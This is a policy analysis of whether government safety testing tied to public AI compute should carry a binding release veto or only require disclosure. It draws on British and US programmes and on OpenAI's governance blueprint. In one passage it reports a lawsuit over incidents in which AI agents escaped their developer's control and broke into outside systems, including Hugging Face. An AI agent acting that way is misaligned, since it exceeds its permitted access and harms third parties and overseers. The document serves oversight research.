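# Binding vetoes and information-only government testing as conditions of public compute for AI developers

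## What are the two designs, and what does public compute have to do with them?

Public compute is computing power for training AI that a government owns, pays for or subsidises and allocates to developers. In return, the government could require a public body to test the safety of each model trained with that compute before anyone outside the company can use it. This condition has two basic designs. Under a binding veto, a public authority can delay, restrict or forbid release after testing. Under information-only testing, the developer must submit the model and share results, but it alone decides on release. Either condition would be part of the compute agreement, which is the contract, grant or access terms under which the developer gets the compute.

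*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes several existing forms of public compute: national supercomputers, dedicated AI clusters such as Britain's AI Research Resource, networks of smaller data centres, and vouchers that users spend with commercial cloud companies. Some Chinese cities give AI start-ups vouchers that cut their computing costs by 40 to 50 per cent. But most schemes mainly serve researchers.

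### Training, weights, release and the testers

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Thousands of specialised chips process a huge body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until the model performs well. More compute has reliably produced more capable models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) found that the compute used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months since 2010. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2.

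Regulators use such counts to decide which models to scrutinize. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required reports above 10²⁶. The count is only a proxy for danger, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips and some narrow models, such as those for biology, could be dangerous with far less compute.

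A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the file of weights has the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training did, perhaps a few dozen chips by Sastry and colleagues' estimate.

Release means making a model available outside the developer, through a service or by publishing its weights. A service runs on machines the developer controls, so the developer can monitor use and shut the service down, but it cannot recall published weights. More cautious options include gradual release and gated access, both listed in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A developer's in-house use of its own model is not release by this definition, so a condition tied to release does not cover it. This gap matters because Sastry and colleagues think some risks could be worse inside the company, where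 a model may be able to reach private code and its own weights.

A safety institute is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI's testing concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May. Testers measure what a model can do and look for ways around its safeguards, a practice called red teaming. Their tests can flag a safe model (a false alarm) or pass a dangerous one (a miss).

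Few countries look ready to act on such tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers 24 countries, and fewer than 30 per cent of them had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how AI systems are used.

### Why subsidised compute should carry oversight at all

Sastry and colleagues make the core argument in a footnote to their 2024 paper. Private industry holds most AI compute, so governments have good reason to subsidise it for universities, charities and small firms. But compute also makes models powerful, so a subsidy that lets a group build something useful also lets it build something dangerous. Sastry and colleagues expect the overwhelming majority of nonprofit and academic users to do good with subsidised compute. But they note that badly supervised research money in other fields has paid for unjustifiably risky work, and conclude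 that subsidised compute "must therefore still be subject to oversight."

The footnote does not specify the kind of oversight. Heim and Anderljung, who helped write the paper, had been more specific two years earlier. *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) advised the task force planning a US public compute scheme to place more duties on projects that received more compute. A project with little compute would describe its plans, sign a code of conduct and face occasional spot checks. A project with a lot would go through an extended review, possibly with external audits or red teaming, and would need a policy on publication and later use. *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) put the same idea to the British government that August, but the British review did not adopt it. *Response to the UK's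 Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023) complained that the review recommended a national AI cluster but offered nothing practical on governing its use.

Most recipients of public compute today are not building the most powerful models. Heim and Anderljung noted in 2022 that every system to set a new record for training compute since 2016 had come from a private lab. If university allocations came with a testing condition, much of the testing would therefore be on models well behind the frontier. The argument for such a condition is stronger if governments pay for the largest training runs, because they would then be directly funding the development of models that pose frontier risks. Belfield expected those runs to exceed the budget of almost every company by 2030, and he sketches a joint project of the US, its allies and industry to carry them out.

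None of these authors chooses between a veto and a report for public compute. Heim and Anderljung come closest by proposing review before publication, but they don't say who makes the final decision if the review goes badly.

### One developer under both designs

Suppose a start-up called Larkfield wants to train a large language model but can't afford the chips. The government offers it three months on a national cluster. The agreement requires Larkfield to give the safety institute access to the finished model for 30 days before any release. Larkfield signs, trains the model and submits it. To submit it, Larkfield might give the testers a private connection for sending the model questions, or it might hand over the weights, which allows deeper tests but creates another place they could be stolen from.

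On day 20, the testers find that, with some coaxing, the model will guide a novice through a difficult step in making a toxin. The two designs are identical up to this point, including the report the testers write.

With a binding veto, the report goes to the authority named in the agreement, which issues a stop order, a formal decision that forbids, suspends or reverses a release. In Belfield's outline of "release gate" regulation, written for frontier developers generally, the regulator can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of refusing outright. Larkfield could then add a filter, and the authority could lift the order after the institute tests again. Larkfield could also appeal if it thinks the testers were wrong.

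With information-only testing, Larkfield gets the report and the government keeps a copy. Under the agreement, Larkfield may fix the problem or release the model unchanged on day 31, but it may not skip the test or withhold the results. These obligations distinguish information-only testing from the purely voluntary kind now in use in the United States, where an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government 30 days with certain new models before other trusted partners get them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the obvious weakness of voluntary testing, which is that major developers can decline. A developer that has signed a compute agreement can't decline without breaking it.

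If the toxin finding was a false alarm, the veto has needlessly delayed Larkfield by weeks, whereas under information-only testing Larkfield could have gone ahead. If the testers missed a real danger, Larkfield releases the model under either design. So almost all of a veto's extra safety comes from cases where the testers are right about a danger and the developer would have released the model anyway. The veto can also hold a model whose tests aren't finished. How much a veto is worth depends on how often developers would release despite a correct warning, and on how many false alarms a country will accept to stop them.

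### A condition is not a law

A compute agreement binds the developers who sign it, while a law binds everyone in its scope, whoever paid for their chips. In their ideas for Britain, Whittlestone and colleagues list external review for large users of the national cluster separately from a duty on AI companies in general to report, or perhaps one day license, very large training runs. Belfield proposes letting companies amass large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. This is regulation with chips as the enforcement tool, though it resembles a compute condition, because it would cover chips a company buys with its own money.

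A developer that breaks a law may face fines or prosecution, while one that breaks a compute agreement faces whatever the agreement provides, typically the loss of its allocation and perhaps a demand for repayment. The agreement also has to define what it covers. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) needs much less compute than the original run and can make a model less safe. If Larkfield fine-tunes its approved model on rented chips in the autumn, a carelessly drafted agreement won't specify whether the new version needs a test.

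Most existing laws, bills, orders and company proposals on government testing address frontier developers in general. Someone drafting a compute agreement can borrow their clauses, but they don't show that any public compute comes with such terms. A government that signs an information-only agreement also keeps its other powers. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and it describes no compute agreement behind that step.

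### The state's leverage over time

Chips are physical, so whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and two users can't have the same computing time. This puts the state in a strong position before the award, because Larkfield gets no public compute if it refuses the terms.

During training, the state can still cut off the compute, and a half-finished run is of little use. But supplying the compute tells the state only a limited amount about the run. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), billing records and basic technical data are probably enough for a compute provider to tell that a job is a large training run and how much compute it has used. To tell whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation, the provider currently needs direct access to the developer's code and data. An agreement meant to ensure that models are tested therefore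 has to require the developer to hand them over.

Once the training run ends, the government loses most of its leverage, because Larkfield copies the weights to its own storage and no longer needs the government's chips. The government can refuse the next allocation, but how much that threat matters depends on how much Larkfield wants one. The government keeps a little more leverage if Larkfield needs public machines to serve its customers, since a popular service can take thousands of chips. Sastry and colleagues describe a rule under which developers would submit audit results before getting compute for a large deployment. But Larkfield can rent chips for deployment elsewhere. If it publishes the weights, the government has nothing left to withhold, because individual copies run on so little hardware that nobody can reliably find them.

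This timing is a bigger problem for a veto than for information-only testing. When the state's position is weakest, testing requires the developer to provide some access and wait a while, whereas a veto requires it to shelve a finished product. A veto therefore needs some means of enforcement besides the compute, such as penalties that the parties fix in advance. The weights could also stay on the public cluster until testing is over. Heim and Anderljung's 2022 proposals were a step in that direction, with public compute schemes hosting models and offering them as a monitored service. Withholding the weights from the developer itself would go much further, and a commercial developer might well object.

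### Four choices in the drafting

The drafter of a testing condition has to specify the decision-holder, the person or body that decides whether a model may be released. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) separates the right to release a dangerous capability from the right to approve a particular use of the model inside a business. The developer is the decision-holder under information-only testing. A veto could give that role to the institute that ran the tests, a regulator or a minister, each of which has different reasons to approve or refuse a release. Sastry and colleagues, discussing a more speculative scheme in which several parties must approve a large training run, warn that a veto can concentrate enormous power in whoever holds it.

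The testing window is the period before release in which government testers have access to the model. It needs a default rule for whether the developer may release the model if the window ends before the tests are finished. That rule can undo the choice between a binding veto and information-only testing. If release is allowed, an institute that works too slowly loses its chance to use a veto and can only report its findings late. If the hold continues instead, an understaffed institute can block a model without finding anything wrong with it.

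Developers also need a quick way to appeal a stop order, because the frontier moves so fast that a model may be obsolete by the time a year-long appeal succeeds. Appeals matter less for information-only testing, though a developer may still want to contest a damaging report before the government passes it on.

The two designs may also differ in how many developers accept them. Davies and Vipra suggest safety testing as a possible condition of public compute, but in the same passage they warn against terms so restrictive that they deter valuable work. How strongly a condition deters a developer depends on its outside option, the best source of compute it has if it refuses the public offer. A university group with no other way to train its model will accept almost any terms. A company with a cloud partner can refuse, train the same model on private chips and avoid government testing unless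 a law requires it. Compared with information-only testing, a veto holds back more of the dangerous models that testers catch, but it may mean that fewer models are tested. The developers who leave over a veto may also tend to be those building the most capable models, since they often have the best alternatives.

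## Do any public compute programmes require safety testing today?

The published terms of Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) and the main documents of its American counterpart, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), do not require users to submit a model to a safety institute before releasing it, and they do not give any safety institute the power to stop the release. For Britain, this finding is based on the main access terms of AIRR's Isambard-AI supercomputer, an excerpt from the grant terms behind them, and the rules of three application routes. For the United States, it is based on a NAIRR call for proposals, a Senate bill to make NAIRR permanent, and the acceptable use policy of ACCESS, a network of publicly funded research computers.

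A compute-linked veto may exist in a programme this finding does not cover, such as the EU's EuroHPC supercomputers and AI Factories, IndiaAI, South Korea's sovereign foundation model project, Canada's compute fund or California's CalCompute. Governments are also starting new schemes quickly. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that governments announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

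### Who gets British compute, and how much

AIRR's two main machines are Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Zenith at the University of Cambridge. Users receive an allowance in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour. There are three main ways to get an allowance. The first is the Rapid Access route, for small companies developing products before launch, which UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, describes in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The second, the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), was for larger scientific projects and closed in July. The third belongs to Sovereign AI, a £500 million government unit that backs British AI start-ups and sets out the route's terms in *Offer Beyond Investment*.

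| Route | Who may apply | GPU hours per project | Rough training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Access | UK companies up to medium size | 20,000 | 3 × 10²² operations |
| AI open access call | UK researchers and developers in universities, industry and the public sector | 50,000 to 1.4 million | up to 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups doing substantive AI research in the UK | up to 1 million | up to 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

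The last column is a rough estimate that assumes each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak. On that assumption, the largest allocation would provide about a tenth of the training compute of GPT-4, a model from 2023. The whole of Isambard-AI could match GPT-4's training compute in a little over three months, but none of these routes gives one user the whole machine.

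All three routes check the applicant or the proposal before the project starts. For Rapid Access, an official checks whether the project is in scope, whether the compute would add value, and whether anyone has raised compliance concerns. The applicant can have access within two weeks. Applicants to the open access call reviewed one another's proposals, and one of the four criteria was how they would handle ethical issues and responsible research. Sovereign AI carries out due diligence and expects companies to obey the law, including copyright law. None of the published rules provides for another check once the model exists.

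For most allocations this may not matter much, because a general-purpose model trained from scratch on so little compute would be well behind the frontier. But training compute is a poor guide to the risks of specialised biology models, and Sovereign AI is paying for some of those. In April 2026, the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* named the first six start-ups to receive compute. One of them, Twig Bio, is building a model that designs microbial strains for manufacturing. Another, Prima Mente, trains models on DNA and gene expression to study brain disease. Nothing in the announcement suggests that either model is dangerous, but a safety institute might reasonably want to examine both.

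The same announcement shows that the state can attach conditions to compute that go beyond how companies use the machine. Sovereign AI obtained a right of first refusal from several of the six companies, which gives it the first chance to invest when they next raise money. The government therefore already signs compute agreements whose obligations continue after the training run, though it has used them to seek a share of the profits.

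### What users of Isambard-AI owe in return

An institution that uses Isambard-AI enters into a contract with the University of Bristol, whose *Access Terms* require it to keep to the approved project, secure its accounts, comply with export controls and data protection law, and publish its useful results. The terms also ban commercial use of the machine. This ban seems to conflict with access routes for companies preparing to launch a product, unless the companies' award letters relax it. Those letters could also add other conditions, including a safety test.

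If a safety institute could forbid release, the contract would need an exception to the duty to publish. The standard terms give users free compute in exchange for sharing what they learn, so release is the default. A researcher who decided that a model's weights were too dangerous to publish would have to argue that a paper about the model was enough.

Three other clauses come closer to oversight of the model itself:

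- Bristol may share details of a user's project and "Material" with UKRI, or with any public authority that requires them. The definition of Material includes computational results, so it probably covers a trained model. The government could learn that the model exists and something about it, but the clause doesn't oblige the user to let anyone test it.
- Users must run AI in line with "any governmental guidance" as well as the law. If ministers issued guidance that developers should have their models tested before release, Bristol could argue that the contract already made it binding. A user could reply that the clause covers only what happens on the machine.
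- Users are responsible for following export control law in relation to the project's output. If an export rule covered a model, sending it abroad without a licence would also break the contract. The government would be the decision-holder in that case, but its power would come from the statute.

The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* reproduces part of the grant under which UKRI paid for Isambard-AI. The grant's ethics clause requires any work that needs approval to get it before starting. The clause doesn't subject users' models to ethics review, because the grant defines "the Project" as buying, installing and running the machine, and expressly excludes the research that users do on it.

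The grant lists Britain's safety institute, under an earlier name (the Frontier Model Taskforce), as a public body that may use Isambard-AI for research. This could make testing easier, since the institute could examine a model on the cluster where the developer trained it. But the grant also assumes that none of the institute's use of the machine will "flow through to commercial outcomes". Clearing a start-up's product for sale might well count as a commercial outcome, so UKRI would probably want to rewrite that line before the institute tested commercial models there.

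### The American programmes

NAIRR connects researchers to computers, data and models that federal agencies and private companies contribute. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs it and says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024. NSF is now setting up a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* describes the pilot's open call. Researchers and educators at American universities, non-profits and public agencies can apply, as can start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants. Awards last a year. The call invites proposals on AI safety and proposals to create open-source foundation models, but it mentions no test before the developer publishes the weights. The six criteria for judging proposals in earlier NAIRR Pilot instructions included technical feasibility, the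 team's experience and its need for compute, but not the risk posed by the resulting model.

Congress is considering whether to make NAIRR permanent by law. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), which four senators introduced in April, would keep eligibility close to the pilot's and exclude people who work for certain foreign governments. NAIRR's managers would have to follow federal research security rules, which are meant to protect research from foreign interference. They would also have to encourage users to make software developed with NAIRR resources open source. The bill doesn't specify whether model weights count as software. If they do, it would encourage developers to release weights openly, which can't be undone. The bill doesn't require developers to test models before release. A House version has passed in committee, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385,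 CREATE AI Act* (2026).

ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) shows what American researchers usually agree to when they use shared public machines, though it may not apply to every NAIRR user. Allocations are for open research intended for publication, and users may not seek financial gain. They must protect their passwords, report security breaches and credit ACCESS in their papers. As at Bristol, the rules mostly protect the computer and the funder's purpose.

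The Genesis Mission is a better candidate for a testing condition, because its ambitions are much closer to the frontier. Trump's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) orders the Energy Department to build a national platform for AI in science, which will link federal supercomputers, government data and automated laboratories. The department's template contract, DOE's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a* (2026), lists "the development and deployment of self-improving AI models" as one means to its goals.

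Genesis has no single set of access terms. Nuclear Engineering International's *Trump launches Genesis AI science drive* reported that outside partners would join through research agreements, user facility partnerships or other arrangements. Any requirement to submit a model for testing would therefore be in an individual contract, and the finding about NAIRR doesn't apply to those contracts.

The Energy Department may also have less leverage over these partners than Bristol has over a university group. The partners include xAI, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, and companies supply much of the compute to the government. DOE's *U.S. Department of Energy Announces More Than $800 Million in Partner Commitments* (2026) lists computing credits, cloud infrastructure and access to foundation models among the contributions. A company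 that lends the government its own chips and models can easily leave if it dislikes a condition. Such a partner may want federal data and laboratories from Genesis, and a testing condition might have more force if the government attached it to those.

### Could any sanction reach a finished model?

Suppose Larkfield, the start-up from the earlier example, trains its language model on Isambard-AI under the standard terms. The safety institute tests the model on its own initiative and finds the same problem with the toxin. Larkfield intends to publish the weights anyway.

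Bristol can suspend Larkfield's access if Bristol or UKRI thinks the company is breaking the terms. It can close the account for a serious breach, or if Larkfield's use of the machine poses a security risk to anyone else. These powers are much weaker once Larkfield has copied the weights, because Bristol gets no intellectual property rights in the model and no clause lets it order Larkfield to delete the weights or shut down a service.

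Bristol may halt or slow a user's data transfers when necessary to protect the machine, other users' work or the university's "legitimate interests". If a finished model's weights were still on the cluster, Bristol could in principle use this power to keep them there. The drafters probably had overloaded networks and hacked accounts in mind, and a court might doubt that public safety is one of the university's legitimate interests. This power is the closest thing in the British terms to a hold on release, but it belongs to a university computing service that has no duty to consult the safety institute.

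Bristol can also sue for losses that a breach causes, including damage to its reputation. Larkfield would have to cover Bristol's costs if a third party brought a claim over Larkfield's use of the machine. These liabilities might make a cautious company hesitate to release a dangerous model, but the money would be due only after someone had suffered harm. The terms don't require a user in breach to repay the value of the compute. With a million GPU hours to repay, a clause requiring this would be a much more predictable deterrent than a lawsuit over reputational damage.

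A funder can also threaten to refuse future awards. Under the Isambard-AI grant, UKRI can demand a report within three months of the end of the award, and it won't consider another application from the grant holder while that report is overdue. This rule applies to Bristol, not to the machine's users, but a compute programme could easily apply the same rule to users whose test results are overdue. It would work best on universities, which apply for compute repeatedly, and worst on a start-up that needed only one large training run.

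The British government can also pause a project on AIRR to make room for urgent national work, though officials promise to help reschedule the project afterwards. In the United States, a user who breaks the ACCESS rules may lose access to the whole network, and Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities, can cut users off without notice. None of these powers covers a model after a user has moved it off the machine.

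### Proposals to tie compute to oversight

Several proposals would add a condition. The Institute for Law & AI sees the Genesis order as a good moment to modernise federal oversight of research that could be used for harm as well as good, particularly in fields such as biotechnology. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends that funders of public-interest AI make renewal depend on regular outcome reports. This would give funders some continuing influence, but only over developers who want more support. The tiered scheme that Whittlestone and colleagues proposed for AIRR is closer to a testing condition, but large users would have to either demonstrate responsible use or submit their systems to outside scrutiny, so a developer with good paperwork might never face a test.

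Belfield goes furthest, proposing to reserve large stocks of advanced chips for companies that accept oversight. A developer who refused would have no lawful way to train the riskiest models. The rules would apply above a threshold of training compute, which was around 10²⁶ operations when he wrote in 2024. He expected them to cover five to ten companies, each with one or two such runs a year.

The duties would grow over time. Companies would first have to notify the government of a planned run, and later submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. They would also have to protect the weights to increasingly strict standards. Auditors would look for secret training runs by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that fails to respond in time may be running undeclared work. The release gate would come last. Belfield also suggests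 that regulators might eventually have to approve each training run in advance, giving the full scheme two vetoes, one before training and one before release.

Within a country, developers could not avoid the condition in Belfield's scheme by training on private chips, because it applies to any sufficiently large cluster, whoever owns it. A company could still move abroad, so he also proposes an international agreement under which countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. He acknowledges that building all this could take decades, and that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made huge clusters less important.

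A government that owns the cluster could do without most of these mechanisms. It already sees the proposal before training starts, and it can secure the weights and track chip use itself. Only one of Belfield's four stages, the release gate, depends heavily on the developer's cooperation after the training run.

Britain could start by requiring safety testing from users of its own machines. Bristol can change the access terms whenever it reasonably thinks a change is needed, for instance to keep up with regulation, and users accept the new terms by continuing to use the system. A new clause requiring users to submit their models to the safety institute could therefore bind projects already under way. Bristol probably couldn't add a veto unless UKRI first amended its grant, which obliges Bristol to make users publish their useful results.

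## How does information-only testing work, and what gives it force?

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June 2026, proposes one version of information-only testing. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed the same day, describes another (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Neither makes testing a condition of public compute, and only OpenAI's version would require the developer to take the test and publish the results.

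### From submission to release

OpenAI wants Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and technical capacity. Testers would measure what the model can do, check how well its safeguards work, and judge the risk of the system as the developer plans to offer it. The rules would specify when an updated version needs another evaluation. Meanwhile, the developer could share the model with other outside testers.

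CAISI would then recommend fixes, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy, and it would have to publish the findings and its response. It could also deploy if CAISI missed its deadline.

Suppose these rules applied to Larkfield, the start-up whose model helps novices with a difficult step in making a toxin. Larkfield could add a filter, or release the model unchanged and publish its reasons, but it couldn't release the model without disclosing the finding.

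The executive order is much looser. Section 3(a) tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under section 3(b), developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. All of this is voluntary, and section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

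A developer that takes part doesn't have to publish anything or respond to what the testers find. It may not learn what they found, because the order tells agencies to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Since the benchmark measures cyber capabilities, testers who followed it would have no particular reason to look for Larkfield's toxin problem.

Section 3(c) also gives developers limited protection, because it restricts only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, so an agency that can restrict a model under export control law, for example, can still do so. Section 5 also gives developers no right to sue on the basis of the order.

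### Publication

A published test result is harder for the developer to ignore, because customers, journalists and lawmakers can compare the warning with what the developer did about it. But OpenAI doesn't specify whether the developer must publish the result before release or may do so afterwards. If Larkfield puts its weights online on Monday and publishes the findings on Friday, nobody can use the findings to persuade it to wait.

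Another problem is that the developer controls what it discloses. OpenAI would let companies redact their general transparency reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, and presumably their test findings too. Khan (2026) calls these categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything" in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology that critiques the blueprint. OpenAI also proposes annual audits, but Khan notes that they would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether its reports are complete.

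Some redaction is unavoidable, because a full account of how testers got the toxin instructions out of Larkfield's model would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Public reports will therefore often be vaguest about the most dangerous findings, so someone outside the company needs to see the full version.

The White House has kept even the rules of its testing scheme from the public. By 3 August it had finished the framework that the order called for. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but still not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with more than ten AI companies, and *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reported that they disclosed the details only to the companies at the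 meeting.

Three people familiar with the framework said it would not cover models whose weights anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). These models were less capable than the best American ones, but a warning before release matters most for them because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the document and the legal authority behind it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but insisted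 that it disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller labs at a disadvantage.

Their distinction between the rules and the sensitive details matters for a compute condition. If the rules are public, Larkfield can prepare for the test, and outsiders can at least tell whether it had to take one. If the rules are secret too, outsiders can't tell whether a developer ignored a warning or never received one. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian control, wants that oversight in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

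CAISI's own results have also become harder to see. In June, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In November, the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the renamed centre, now CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research.

The halt isn't total. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cites an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISI and Britain's AISI published in July. The two bodies found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on CAISI's draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. Neither publication includes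 results for an American company's model.

OpenAI's design could still work during such a halt, because it makes the developer responsible for publishing the findings. But if the institute can't publish anything, outsiders can't check the developer's account against the testers'.

### Liability

If Larkfield releases its model and someone uses it to make the toxin, the victims' lawyers would want the test report because it would be strong evidence that Larkfield knew about the danger. A company that expects this has a reason to fix the problem before release, even if no regulator can force it to. If the testers found nothing, the report would help Larkfield's defence.

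OpenAI supports holding developers accountable for severe harms, without "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". Khan regards this as a stance, not a workable legal standard. A law would have to settle how careful a developer must be, who can sue, and whether following the testing rules protects a developer or is only evidence that it took care. Until a law settles these questions, Larkfield can't easily estimate what ignoring the report might cost.

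Secrecy weakens liability considerably. Victims won't ask for a report they don't know exists, and they may struggle to get a classified one into court. They might still win, but they would have to prove by other means that the developer knew.

Lawsuits also come late. Linford (2026) reports in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its AI agents. One was a breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, which happened four months before the suit. The case could make developers more careful, but it can't undo the breach. 高 reported that OpenAI has confirmed its agents broke into outside systems during testing. Some harm can therefore occur before a condition tied to release has any effect.

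Liability may be a weak deterrent for a compute recipient. A start-up that can't afford its own chips probably can't pay the damages from a catastrophe either. Once the possible damages exceed everything the company owns, increasing them does little to change its behaviour.

### Government purchasing

OpenAI proposes that federal agencies ban frontier systems from government computers and devices unless those systems have been through a recognised safety evaluation. Agencies would also stop buying products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work.

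This rule gives a developer a reason to take the test, but not to act on the result. If Larkfield completed the evaluation, ignored the toxin finding and released the model, it would still satisfy the rule as OpenAI describes it. To reward developers for fixing problems, agencies would have to read the reports and refuse to buy models with serious unresolved findings. That would be something like a veto over government purchases, but the developer could still sell to everyone else.

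Test results can create purchasing pressure even if they are never published. The buyer and the tester are both part of the government, so an agency can act on a confidential report if the institute is allowed to share it. The pressure is stronger when the developer wants government customers. A company that sells defence software has far more to lose than a university group that intends to give its model away.

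### Boards and private customers

Directors can also act on a confidential report if they receive it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its frontier models, a team that checks those controls, and an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

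A committee like this could give a government test report weight inside a company. Directors who had read about the toxin would find it hard to claim later that managers had hidden it from them. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and by November his administration hadn't explained how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News. A start-up like Larkfield may also have no independent directors to put on a committee.

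Customers can act on test results only if the findings are published or at least shared in a confidential briefing. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, made this case to the White House in June after reports that CAISI had to stop publishing. He said its research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Pressure from customers can work much faster than a lawsuit because they can switch suppliers without proving that anyone was negligent.

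Some findings reach customers through system cards, the documents developers publish about a model and its tests. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI but none found by America's CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing new, or the companies may have left its findings out. Customers can't tell which, but they could if the findings had to be published.

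### The government's other powers

A developer may also heed a confidential report because it fears what the government will do next. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the White House was in effect running a system of "soft compliance". Taking part is nominally voluntary, but she thinks a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that the company's model threatens national security.

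Events in June support her. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order that led the company to take two of its top models offline. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request.

But these cases show the government's power more than the influence of test reports. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, yet Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Neither officials nor AI companies are legally required to listen to CAISI. If a clean report doesn't reliably protect a developer and a bad one doesn't reliably lead to a response, the developer has less reason to care about the findings than about its standing in Washington.

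### A red team with a disclosure rule

Khan's main objection is that an evaluator that can't withhold permission isn't really a gate. She describes OpenAI's scheme as a "well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". The developer risks its reputation before release and may face a lawsuit afterwards. Khan thinks this is workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophic risks, because disclosure doesn't prevent a release that the testers warned against, and liability comes only after the disaster.

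This seems right, though it matters less for models that a developer can fix or withdraw after release, which is where information-only testing works best. If Larkfield offers its model only as a service, public criticism could persuade it to add a filter a week after release. Someone might misuse the model during that week, but the filter could still prevent most of the harm. Changing its mind a week later would achieve very little if Larkfield had published the weights.

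In the blueprint, OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs many sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". This follows a passage about letting companies share models with other testers, and it is a good reason for that policy, since one team may catch another's missed danger or false alarm. But a government could consult a dozen testers and still let one authority forbid release. Opponents of a veto also have to show that the authority would do more harm through errors or abuse than it prevented.

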